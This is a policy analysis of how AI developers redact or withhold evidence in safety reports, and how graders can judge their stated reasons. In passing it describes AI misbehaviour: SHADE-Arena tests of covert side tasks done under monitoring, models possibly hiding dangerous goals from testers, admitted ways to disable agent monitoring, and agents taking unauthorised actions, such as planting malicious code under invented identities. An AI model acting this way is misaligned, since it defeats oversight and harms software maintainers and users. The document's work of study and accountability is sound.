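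Both changes kept the rule that a listed company may not redact anything material, however secret it is, and that rule is the more useful lesson for AI safety reports. California's law has no equivalent, so a developer may redact the evidence its conclusion rests on if that evidence is a trade secret. An outright ban on redacting material information would go too far, since the most important result may also be the most dangerous to publish. A reasonable substitute would be to require developers to state whether the redacted text is material. They would be making that judgment themselves, as companies have done since 2019, but it would be on record.

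### Anthropic's redactions in 2026

Anthropic has published several long risk reports with marked redactions, which makes it the easiest developer to study. A developer that marks nothing would give a grader less to criticise, so the faults below should not count as evidence that Anthropic is less open than its competitors.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 covers the risk that the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considers this risk very low but not negligible. The introduction gives two grounds for redacting text: publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would expose commercial or proprietary information without enough public benefit to justify it. The second ground includes a balancing test, which is more than California requires. A later Anthropic report keeps both grounds but drops the word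 "directly" from the first, which widens the category, though the change may have been purely editorial.

The report is more than 50 pages long and has five redactions, each with a footnote. Four are for intellectual property and one is for public safety. One of the four is in the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its testers. Anthropic points out that the model sometimes gets dates wrong, ignores tools it could use and deletes files by accident, and infers that a model this careless would probably reveal such goals. Anthropic then notes in a footnote that it removed some content to protect intellectual property.

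That footnote shows where text was removed and why, but not how long the text was, what kind of content it contained or whether the argument depends on it. A reader can't tell whether the missing text was further evidence about the model's reliability or a technical aside. Anthropic could have written something like "[About 50 words on our training methods, removed to protect intellectual property. The argument does not depend on them.]". If those details were accurate, the longer marker would hardly help a competitor.

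In this case METR had read the redacted passages and found their labels broadly appropriate, with two corrections. One passage marked as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive, and the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly affect METR's conclusions. METR (2025) had also found the redactions in Anthropic's pilot report justified on balance.

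The mislabelling would matter more under California's law, which protects trade secrets but doesn't list commercial sensitivity as a ground for redaction. Information can be commercially sensitive without being a trade secret, so a developer that relied on the statute to redact such a passage would have to show that it contained a trade secret.

The redactions therefore did little to stop readers testing Anthropic's conclusion, but some unmarked omissions did more. To support its claim that training had not encouraged the model to seek power, Anthropic had another model score every training environment from 0 to 100 for such incentives. The scan failed to run in "a small minority" of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. METR learned privately that the minority was 4% of the environments and that staff had checked them and thought they looked no more worrying than the rest.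 Because of this and other details of the scans, METR downgraded a significant objection to a minor one. Public readers saw only "a small minority", with no bracket to mark the missing figure.

The same happened with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly carry out a second task while appearing to work on the first. Anthropic reported a success rate of 18% when the model could reason at length under monitoring. It privately told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers of the public version could not make either adjustment.

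### A report with no black bars

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes a section on whether its models could automate research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see and that the evidence presented was inadequate to establish the conclusion. The review also noted that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the section, so a grader who only counted redactions might have given it full marks.

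The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. METR, which had received the questions privately, found that the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. One of the 16 also never answered the question directly. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and the months of public use without any credible report of such automation.

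Publishing the answer options would have taken a line or two and let readers see how little the survey ruled out. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness in either direction. A grader does better to start from the conclusion, list the evidence it rests on, and check whether each item is in the public text, behind a marked gap, or absent.

Elsewhere in the same report, a marked gap has the opposite problem and gives the reader almost no information. Anthropic's table of contents lists item 7.7 as "[Appendix redacted]", with no title. It comes between an appendix on the company's security tiers and one on protecting model weights, so a reader might guess that it also deals with security. A short generic title would have removed the guesswork, and seems unlikely to be dangerous unless the subject's existence was itself a secret.

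### Bad news behind a marker

By August 2026 Anthropic's risk report had grown to 186 pages. Two of its redactions concerned information that reflected badly on the company, and Anthropic described one of these gaps much better than the other.

The better redaction covers weaknesses in the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents for misbehaviour. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admits in the public version that monitoring doesn't reach all of the agents' activity and that there are simple ways to disable it. Anthropic gives the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and the training data of future models. Even if that precaution is unnecessary, readers know what kind of information is missing, why, and that it is unfavourable, so they can trust the monitoring less without knowing how to defeat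 it. rud.is called the decision reasonable but counted it as a notable gap in transparency.

The other redaction removed an entire incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how it came to light. Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents, messages and code and had it check the draft for omissions and excessive redaction. According to the resulting review, which Anthropic published, the incident was among the most informative about the model's alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend), and the company could have described it in general terms.

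Such a version might have given the month, whether the model had acted against instructions, how staff found out, whether anyone outside the company was affected and whether the incident changed the risk rating. The last detail would have been especially useful because Anthropic raised its rating for this type of risk from "very low" to "low" in the same report. It attributed the change to previously disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. Without some account of the redacted incident, a reader can't judge whether the rating should be higher than "low".

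Anthropic called the review's three criticisms fair. According to The Next Web, the company added that two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, and the redacted incident was not one of the two. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a criticism of its own redaction, since readers would otherwise have had little idea how important the missing incident was. But a grader should not treat the review as independent confirmation, because Anthropic built the model and chose what the model could read.

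However well a developer describes its marked gaps, outside readers can't tell from them whether it left out anything else. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring, but only on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". A developer could state that it has marked every passage it removed from the full version, and a reviewer with both versions could check the claim by comparing them. METR came close to this when it counted five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found a footnote for each. But the comparison can't reveal what the developer left out of both versions, such as the scan's failure in 4% of environments.

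## Information-hazard reasons: how to judge them

When a developer says that a detail is too dangerous to publish, a grader can't read the detail to check, but usually knows what kind of detail it is. That is often enough to judge the claim. For example, the name of a pathogen might help someone make a weapon, but it is hard to see how a confidence interval would help an attacker.

### What the term covers

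*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as any risk from spreading true information, whether the information does the harm itself or enables someone to cause it. The clearest case is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be hazardous, because a skilled person may be able to work out the details. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible is hazardous, as when the first nuclear bomb showed that such a weapon could be built.

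Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which drawing attention to an idea increases the risk of harm. An attacker has to find a promising method among many, and a safety report that singles one out shortens the search, even if every fact about it is already in the open literature. A grader therefore can't reject a reason for withholding information just because the information is public somewhere. Secrecy can also draw attention, since an attacker who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

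McCaslin and colleagues give narrower examples for chemical and biological tests. They would withhold detailed information on how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, on how to carry out critical parts of an attack, and on specific pathogens if that information isn't widely known. All three examples use the word "detailed". A sentence saying that a test covers virology, or that the model scored 41% on it, gives no such detail.

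Graders need a narrow sense of "information hazard", in which the harm falls on the public. Bostrom's definition is much wider, because it also includes harm to whoever holds the information. His list has an "intellectual property hazard" for a company whose competitors learn its secrets and an "embarrassment hazard" for one whose reputation suffers. A developer could therefore correctly use Bostrom's term for an awkward test result.

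### Other reasons for secrecy

Some good reasons for withholding content are unrelated to public safety. McCaslin and colleagues don't want their standard to force anyone to reveal proprietary methods. But withholding a trade secret needs a different justification from withholding a hazard, because the concern is that a competitor will use it. The design of a developer's automated grader, for example, might help a rival company a lot but wouldn't help someone make a nerve agent.

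Developers also want to keep test questions out of the training data of later models. This is a good reason to keep most of a question set private, but not to withhold the number of questions, the answer format or human scores. It is a weak reason for publishing no example, since a developer can publish one question and drop it from future versions of the test.

A developer is unlikely to say it withheld something because it was embarrassing, but Bostrom points out that exposure can do harm. He cites a study that found evidence that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent once the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. STREAM asks developers to describe staff disagreements over a test result, and a developer could object on the same grounds. That argument would justify leaving out names, but a short summary of the disagreement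 should do little harm.

The same fact can be both dangerous and embarrassing. The monitoring weaknesses that Anthropic left out of its August 2026 report made the company look bad, and a full account might also have made them easier to exploit. A grader doesn't have to determine which motive led to the omission. A real danger is a good reason to withhold information even if the developer also wanted to avoid embarrassment, but if embarrassment is the only harm, the developer should get no more credit than for an unexplained omission. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, so it is fair to expect a developer to explain the hazard rather than just assert it.

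### Which details an attacker could use

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, has proposed three tiers for reporting biological tests in its 2025 *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Developers would publish the first tier, share the second with trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, and restrict the third to the few parties who need it to manage the risk.

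The last column of the table gives the Forum's position. The middle column is a judgment about what an attacker would gain.

| Detail | Use to an attacker | Where the Frontier Model Forum puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of a dangerous laboratory protocol | Instructions to follow | Trusted networks or private |
| A working way around a named model's safeguards | Direct access to dangerous answers | Private, at least until the developer fixes it or a set period has passed |
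| The pathogen in a test question | A shorter search for a weapon | Blacked out in the public example |
| A full threat model (who might attack, and how) | A guide to what experts fear most | Trusted networks |
| Prompts, software tools and further training | Ways to get more out of the model | Trusted networks, perhaps with a public summary |
| Human baseline | Almost none | Public |
| Number of questions | None | Public, at least roughly |
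| Confidence intervals | None | Not listed, but limits on statistical power are public |
| Time staff had to review the results | None | Not listed |

A developer could still object to publishing some of the last four items. For example, a human baseline can show that a model outperforms experts, which might attract people who want that kind of help. The Forum nevertheless wants baselines published, because readers can't interpret a score without them and publishing them probably doesn't add to the risk. The evaluator SecureBio (2026) published such a comparison, reporting that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on its question-and-answer tests. It also said when it had access to the model and that the filter for biological content was off.

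*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) is more cautious about disclosing sample sizes and confidence intervals. It sets out three levels of disclosure to outside evaluators and puts both items at the second, which is for developers that give information security about as much weight as confirming the evaluators' results. A confidence interval alone doesn't help an attacker, but the same level includes more sensitive descriptions of how the developer ran its tests, and this grouping may explain the caution.

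An attacker also can't use information about how much time was allowed for review, but a company might well prefer not to publish it. McCaslin and colleagues note that some past releases left only hours or days to consider the results. If a developer cites danger as the reason for withholding an item near the bottom of the table, embarrassment or a lack of time to write it up is a likelier explanation.

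### Where the Forum and STREAM disagree

The Forum and STREAM agree on most of the harmless details and on publishing a redacted example question, but they disagree about elicitation. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but not enough of them agreed for the Forum to put this in the public tier. The Forum suggests that developers could instead publish the hours they spent or general principles such as the use of tools. STREAM's minimum includes the prompts and the sampling, so a developer that followed the Forum's suggestion could score zero on STREAM's elicitation criterion.

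The Forum's members are among the companies that graders score, so it has an interest in setting a modest standard. Its public tier is therefore more useful as a minimum for disclosure than as a limit on it. A member that withholds information in this tier should be able to explain why its case is different, since its own industry body considers such information generally safe to publish.

How much to disclose may depend on the result, because the Forum lets the result affect the tier for eight of its 18 categories. For example, it would normally name the models tested, but might not if one had a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Some experts also told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Readers need good evidence for such a claim, and a failed attempt at a protocol is less useful to an attacker than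 a successful one. The test questions may still be dangerous, since they can name a promising pathogen even if the model answers incorrectly.

Deciding what to withhold based on the result has a drawback the Forum doesn't discuss. If a developer names its models whenever the results are reassuring, an attacker can infer from missing names that the results weren't. The developer could avoid this by deciding before the test which details to withhold and withholding them whatever the result. Graders would also find it easier to trust a reason the developer gave before it knew the result.

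### What three reports left out in 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 on how much of the information in STREAM they included: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were relatively detailed for their time.

For most tests, two analysts separately compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where they could and by majority vote in a few cases. Only one analyst initially assessed the Gemini report, because time was short. The team sent its assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered their objections before finalising the scores. It followed STREAM's rule of accepting the omission of sensitive material only if a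 third party had vouched for that material.

Reed and colleagues then took the best treatment of each criterion in any of the reports. The total here is 23, apparently because some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

- At least one report fully met 8 of the 23 criteria.
- At least one report partly met another 8, and none did better.
- No report met the other 7, even partly.

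Individual tests scored much lower than this composite. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a long-answer test on biological risks. Anthropic's highest-scoring test reached 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's reached 5 of 19. Each company could have raised its score by publishing kinds of detail that a competitor had already published.

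The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find faults in laboratory work, provides the clearest evidence against danger as a general explanation for withholding content. All three companies used some version of the test.

| Detail of the virology test | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence intervals | Omitted | Omitted | Published |
| Human baseline scores | Published | Published | Omitted |

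Google DeepMind published the intervals that OpenAI and Anthropic left out, so those two could hardly have called theirs hazardous. OpenAI and Anthropic also published the human scores that Google DeepMind left out. Differences in habit or effort explain these omissions better than information hazards do.

These harmless details can change how a reader understands the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the same virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had asked for a single correct answer to each question. When SecureBio later used its recommended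 format, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

Danger is a more plausible explanation for some of the seven criteria that no report met. Reed and colleagues single out three of them.

- Example questions: developers may have worried about revealing something dangerous or contaminating future training data. OpenAI had published a redacted example in 2024, however, and one question carries much less risk of contamination than a whole test.
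- Full elicitation details: these might help attackers, but they might also be commercially valuable.
- Results that would have changed the conclusion: here Reed and colleagues don't suggest danger at all. They think developers may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, which is harder to set out in advance. Anthropic had already published thresholds for individual tests, but had not said how they would combine into a higher risk rating.

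Danger could therefore explain two of these three gaps, but both also have other possible explanations. The comparison can't establish the companies' motives. The three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies were not refusing a request, and Reed and colleagues acknowledge that some items may not have occurred to the companies. The sample was small and deliberately drawn from the more open companies. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently.

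No later comparison against STREAM seems to have appeared, so the seven gaps may be out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but it uses the institute's own indicator, so it can't show how many of the 23 criteria the reports on those models would meet. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. A grader who wants to use their results as a benchmark for 2026 should first repeat the comparison on current reports.

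### Four tests for a stated reason

A grader who can't see the missing text can still put four questions to the reason.

1. Is it specific? The developer should name the kind of detail it withheld and the harm that publication could cause.
2. Is it necessary? Publication should give an attacker a real advantage over what is already easy to find.
3. Is it narrow? The developer should have removed only the dangerous part and published the rest.
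4. Is it consistent? If competitors have published the same kind of detail without apparent harm, the developer should explain why its own case is different.

The earlier example of a reasoned omission was "We do not describe our methods here, because they could help someone get dangerous answers out of the model." It names a harm, but "our methods" could mean the prompts, the software tools or the whole procedure. The exact prompts may well need to stay secret, since anyone could paste them into the model, but the time limit and the number of answers per question don't, so the reason is too broad. It also looks inconsistent with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, which described the use of long reasoning and specialised biology tools.

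A careful developer could write this instead:

"We do not publish the 12 prompts we used, because they get the model to answer questions it would normally refuse. Our testers spent 240 hours developing them. They sampled five answers to each question and allowed 120 seconds for each. We will reconsider publishing them once we have fixed the weakness."

This version passes the first three tests and gives readers much more information about the testers' effort. The last sentence matters because many dangers are temporary, and without an end date, content may stay withheld after the danger has passed. The Forum suggests that developers could share a model's weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

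*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) supports the third test by recommending that developers have only narrowly defined rights to redact what outside evaluators write about them. Developers have even more freedom when redacting their own reports, so limits are needed even more there.

If a reason fails, the grader should give the missing detail no more credit than if the report had said nothing about it. A reason that passes still doesn't prove that the testing took place, which only someone who has seen the withheld material can confirm.

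### When harmless details add up

The fourth test is the easiest to apply from outside, but details that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose an attacker has to choose among 10 pathogens, 10 ways of modifying them and 10 ways of producing the result, which makes 1,000 combinations. If one developer's report reveals which pathogen worried its experts most, 100 combinations are left. A second report that reveals the modification leaves 10, and a third that reveals the production method leaves one.

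All three developers would have published the same amount of information, in the sense that each cut the list to a tenth. But the third would have completed the plan, so it could have good reason to withhold a detail no more sensitive than those its peers published. Real attacks don't divide up this neatly, and a complete plan is useless to someone who can't carry it out. Still, the example shows why graders can't decide whether withholding was justified just by checking whether a competitor published something similar.

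The objection applies only to details that narrow the search. An attacker who learns the number of questions, the confidence interval and the time allowed for review still has 1,000 combinations to consider, no matter how many developers publish those details. A developer that relies on the objection should also say in general terms what the withheld detail would combine with, for example "published work on production methods". If even that is too sensitive, the developer can explain the combination privately to an independent reviewer.

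Peer reports used for comparison should also cover models of similar capability. A prompt that gets nonsense from a weak model might get a working protocol from a stronger one, so an older report is poor evidence that the same disclosure is safe today. An apparent lack of harm from an earlier disclosure also proves little, since an attacker is unlikely to say which report was useful.

The peer test can therefore support a demand for an explanation, but it can't show that an omission was unjustified. Graders also can't use it when every developer withholds the same item, as with the seven criteria that Reed and colleagues found no report had met. If graders took common practice as proof that disclosure is dangerous, developers could justify withholding an item by all withholding it.

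### What sustainability standards accept as an excuse

Companies that report on their social and environmental impacts have long had to explain omissions. GRI (2021), which sets standards for these reports, allows only four reasons for leaving out a required item.

| Permitted reason | What the organisation has to explain |
|---|---|
| Not applicable | Why the item doesn't apply |
| Legal prohibition | Which specific prohibition applies |
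| Confidentiality | What the specific constraints are |
| Information unavailable or incomplete | What is missing and why, what the organisation is doing to get it, and by when |

The organisation has to list each omitted item in an index, along with its reason for the omission, so readers can see all the reasons in one place. GRI allows no omissions for seven items, including the period the report covers, corrections to earlier reports and the organisation's policy and practice on outside checks.

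A rubric for safety reports could borrow this structure by adding danger to the public as a permitted reason for withholding content and listing items that this reason never covers. Good candidates for the list are the number of questions, the uncertainty in the results, the model version tested and the time allowed for review. A developer could still decline to publish these items, but it couldn't cite danger to the public as the reason.

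GRI also warns organisations to use the confidentiality and unavailability reasons only in exceptional cases, because frequent use makes a report less credible. A grader could count how often a developer cites danger as its reason for withholding content. A high count would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove bad faith, since a developer that reports on more dangerous tests will have more to withhold.

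The confidentiality reason is the weak point because GRI lets an organisation use it when the organisation considers the information confidential, even if no law forbids publication. The organisation has to describe the constraint but doesn't have to show that publication would harm anyone. A safety rubric that copied this wording would let developers withhold details that are harmless to publish, so it would also need the tests of necessity and narrowness.

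### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists have already argued over whether to publish hazardous results, in a case where experts could read the full text. In 2011, *Science* and *Nature* were considering papers from two teams, funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), that had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus University Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin.

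In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out some of the details, according to *NSABB Recommends Limiting Details In Publication Of Controversial H5N1 Research* (2011). CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* says the board feared bioterrorism and an accidental release. Fouchier's team disagreed but sent *Science* a revised version. The editor of *Nature* recognised the motive, but CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* quotes him calling the recommendations unprecedented and arguing that the full details of such research were essential for public health.

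The recommendation wasn't binding, but both journals held the papers back. The board met again in late March 2012 to consider revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) record a unanimous vote for communicating Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote for communicating Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision. The Scientist reported in April that the director of the NIH and the US health secretary had agreed to full publication of both.

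The danger may still have been real, because the papers the board approved had been revised, and a third of those voting still opposed publishing Fouchier's. But the board's change of position shows that a judgment of danger can be out of date within four months, which is one more reason for developers to review what they withhold each time they publish a new report.

Eighteen advisers who could read Fouchier's paper split their vote on whether it was safe to publish, so a grader who can't read the withheld text has little chance of estimating the danger precisely. The grader can more realistically check the stated reason and leave the finer judgment to someone with access. Even in December, when it was most worried, the board wanted the main findings made public. Similarly, a developer that withholds a laboratory protocol can normally still publish its test score and risk rating.

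The board also wanted a way to share sensitive details with selected people, much as the Forum's second tier would. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* mentions US and Dutch export rules as one obstacle. An American developer that wants a foreign government institute to read its withheld protocols might face similar restrictions, so setting up the trusted network may take some legal work.

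## Claims that results were shared only with government institutes

A developer that won't publish a dangerous protocol can still show it to a government AI institute, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have recently reported working with such institutes. How much this should reassure a reader depends on how the report describes the institute's role. If the developer says it "informed" the institute, it may have sent only a single email, whereas an institute that "tested" the model may have spent weeks trying to get past its safeguards.

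### Five claims that sound alike

The examples in the table are invented.

| What the institute did | Example | What it proves, if true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard about the findings | "We informed UK AISI of our findings." | The institute knows that findings exist | How much detail it got |
| Received the results | "We shared our full results with UK AISI." | The institute could read them | Whether anyone did, and whether the tests were any good |
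| Received the model | "UK AISI had access to the model before release." | The institute could test it | Whether it did, and on which version |
| Ran its own tests | "UK AISI tested the model's cyber capabilities." | Evidence exists that the developer didn't produce | What the tests found |
| Reached a conclusion | "UK AISI found no serious weakness in our safeguards." | The institute made a judgment | How long it looked, and what it couldn't rule out |

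The claims further down the table differ from those above them in kind, not just in strength. An institute can test a model thoroughly without seeing the developer's account of its own tests. If a developer withholds its elicitation methods and writes that UK AISI tested the model, it hasn't claimed that anyone saw the methods. The institute's tests are separate evidence of what the model can do, so they may make the missing account less important, but they don't show that the developer tested carefully.

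Developers often combine several of these claims in a sentence or two. In the external testing section of its April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that it "provided the model to various external groups, including government organizations". It lists four areas of risk, including cyberattacks and weapons, and adds that it used the outside groups' test results in its overall risk assessment. The section doesn't name the government bodies, match them to the four risks or give their conclusions.

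Anthropic gave more detail about Claude Opus 4.7. According to the Future of Life Institute, UK AISI received one pre-release version for cyber tests and another for tests of whether the model misbehaves. For the misbehavior tests, UK AISI ran the model with and without step-by-step reasoning and could read all of the reasoning. Readers therefore know who ran which tests, but the dates are missing and Anthropic wrote the summary of the findings.

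OpenAI's account of its work on GPT-5.5 comes closest to describing a private disclosure of withheld content. The company told the Future of Life Institute that UK AISI had received prototypes of its safeguards along with unpublished information, including the design of its monitoring system and its policy on biological content. The claim is still unsupported, but it is specific enough for UK AISI to confirm or deny.

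### What the institutes do with what they receive

UK AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary agreements to test unreleased models, so a developer can refuse. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Access to that model is limited to selected US organisations, but so was access to its predecessor, Mythos 5, which UK AISI did test. A year earlier, Anthropic had described giving government researchers several versions of its systems during development. A grader therefore can't treat a developer's past cooperation as evidence that a government institute tested its newest model.

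UK AISI described its methods in some detail before it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out three tiers of testing:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a written report.
- If those suggest a worrying increase in ability, staff add manual work, which takes another one to two weeks.
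- For large jumps in ability, experts try to get dangerous help from the model, sometimes alongside experiments with human volunteers. This can take several weeks.

To save time, the institute designs its tests and drafts the form of its report before the model arrives, but it can still run short of time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5.5 before release was between two and three weeks. That is enough for the lighter tiers but perhaps not the heaviest.

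Sharing results with a government institute does not amount to approval. The AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too new for outside tests to certify a model as safe. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the findings as helping companies to "make risk-aware deployment decisions", which leaves the decision with the companies. The findings also go to national security officials and foreign counterparts, so a government can use them even if the developer ignores them.

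The US government can intervene, though not through a licence from CAISI. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and that the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, ordered its suspension within days. The department relied on export controls and cited national security. A grader shouldn't take the absence of such an order as a sign that CAISI examined a model and was satisfied.

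UK AISI restricts sensitive information to staff who need it, and uses code names for companies and each pre-release exercise. It was still working out how to tell developers about findings related to national security. A developer could therefore honestly report that the institute had raised no concerns without knowing everything the institute had concluded.

Either the developer or the evaluator can keep results private. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release results fall under a non-disclosure agreement and that evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI also has the final say over what goes into its own safety reports. It said that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, citing some of the testing by CAISI and UK AISI. When an institute publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the institute or the developer wanted the results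 kept private.

Institutes can publish more freely about models they can get without permission. In September 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. OpenAI says evaluators can publish without its approval if they independently test the released version of a model. However, results from released models come too late to influence the decision to release them.

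### What UK AISI confirmed about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said the model was too good at finding software flaws for a general release. Within about a week, readers could compare that claim with the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The institute first set the model "capture the flag" challenges, in which it had to break into a system to find hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

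The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a third test, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

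The institute also said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It expected the model to do better with a larger computing budget.

A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower, but "UK AISI tested Mythos Preview" would have been true in both months, so a useful claim has to identify the version.

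Because the institute published counts, outsiders can also check how strong the evidence is. If the two versions were equally good, a gap as large as that between 3 and 6 successes out of 10 would still occur by chance more than a third of the time, so the rise on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. A grader couldn't have worked this out from a statement that the institute had found the new version more capable.

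Some readers took the first evaluation to confirm more than it tested. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that it backed up Anthropic's claims about the model's exceptional ability to find vulnerabilities. The evaluation does support those claims in general, since the model found and exploited weaknesses by itself. But the institute's challenges and simulated networks didn't test Anthropic's further claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

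The evaluation also covers only one of the four areas in which Anthropic said outside groups had tested the model. In the evaluation, the institute doesn't say whether it tested the model before or after Anthropic decided to limit the release, or whether it saw any of Anthropic's unpublished results. A grader can treat the cyber results as independently confirmed, but not the rest of Anthropic's statement about external testing.

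UK AISI also publishes findings that developers might not welcome. According to Ticong, UK AISI reported in August 2026 that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a person rejected the code. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

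### The Seoul clause on trusted actors

Developers that share something with governments but not the public can cite an international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

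In clause VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they assess and manage severe risks. But they may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* called the public part of this promise limited.

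The part about private sharing is also loose, since it doesn't define a trusted actor, set a deadline or require the recipient to confirm anything. A company's home government is the one where it has its headquarters, which for Google and xAI is the United States. Google could therefore argue that the clause never specifically required it to give UK AISI anything.

Clause VIII is more useful to a grader. In it, the companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models' risks. A company can keep this promise by saying that no outsiders were involved. Z.ai, which signed under its former name Zhipu, did roughly that when it told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM 5 before release.

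A public score should give credit for meeting clause VIII in a published report, because any reader can see the explanation and hold the company to it. It should not give credit for meeting clause VII, because a company can do that by moving information out of public view. The AI Safety Index has an indicator for the Seoul commitments as a whole, which the Future of Life Institute says measures adherence to pledges to develop safety frameworks. That is reasonable to measure, but a good mark doesn't mean that a government has seen what a particular report leaves out.

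### When did UK AISI get Gemini 2.5 Pro?

In 2025, Google took five months to say publicly whether UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. The dates below come mostly from TIME.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report |
| April 3 | Google's head of product for Gemini calls the release experimental and says the company has already run safety tests |
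| April 16 | Google publishes a short model card |
| April 28 | Google adds a 17-page document that mentions "third-party external testers" but names none |
| August 29 | 60 UK parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its Seoul promises |

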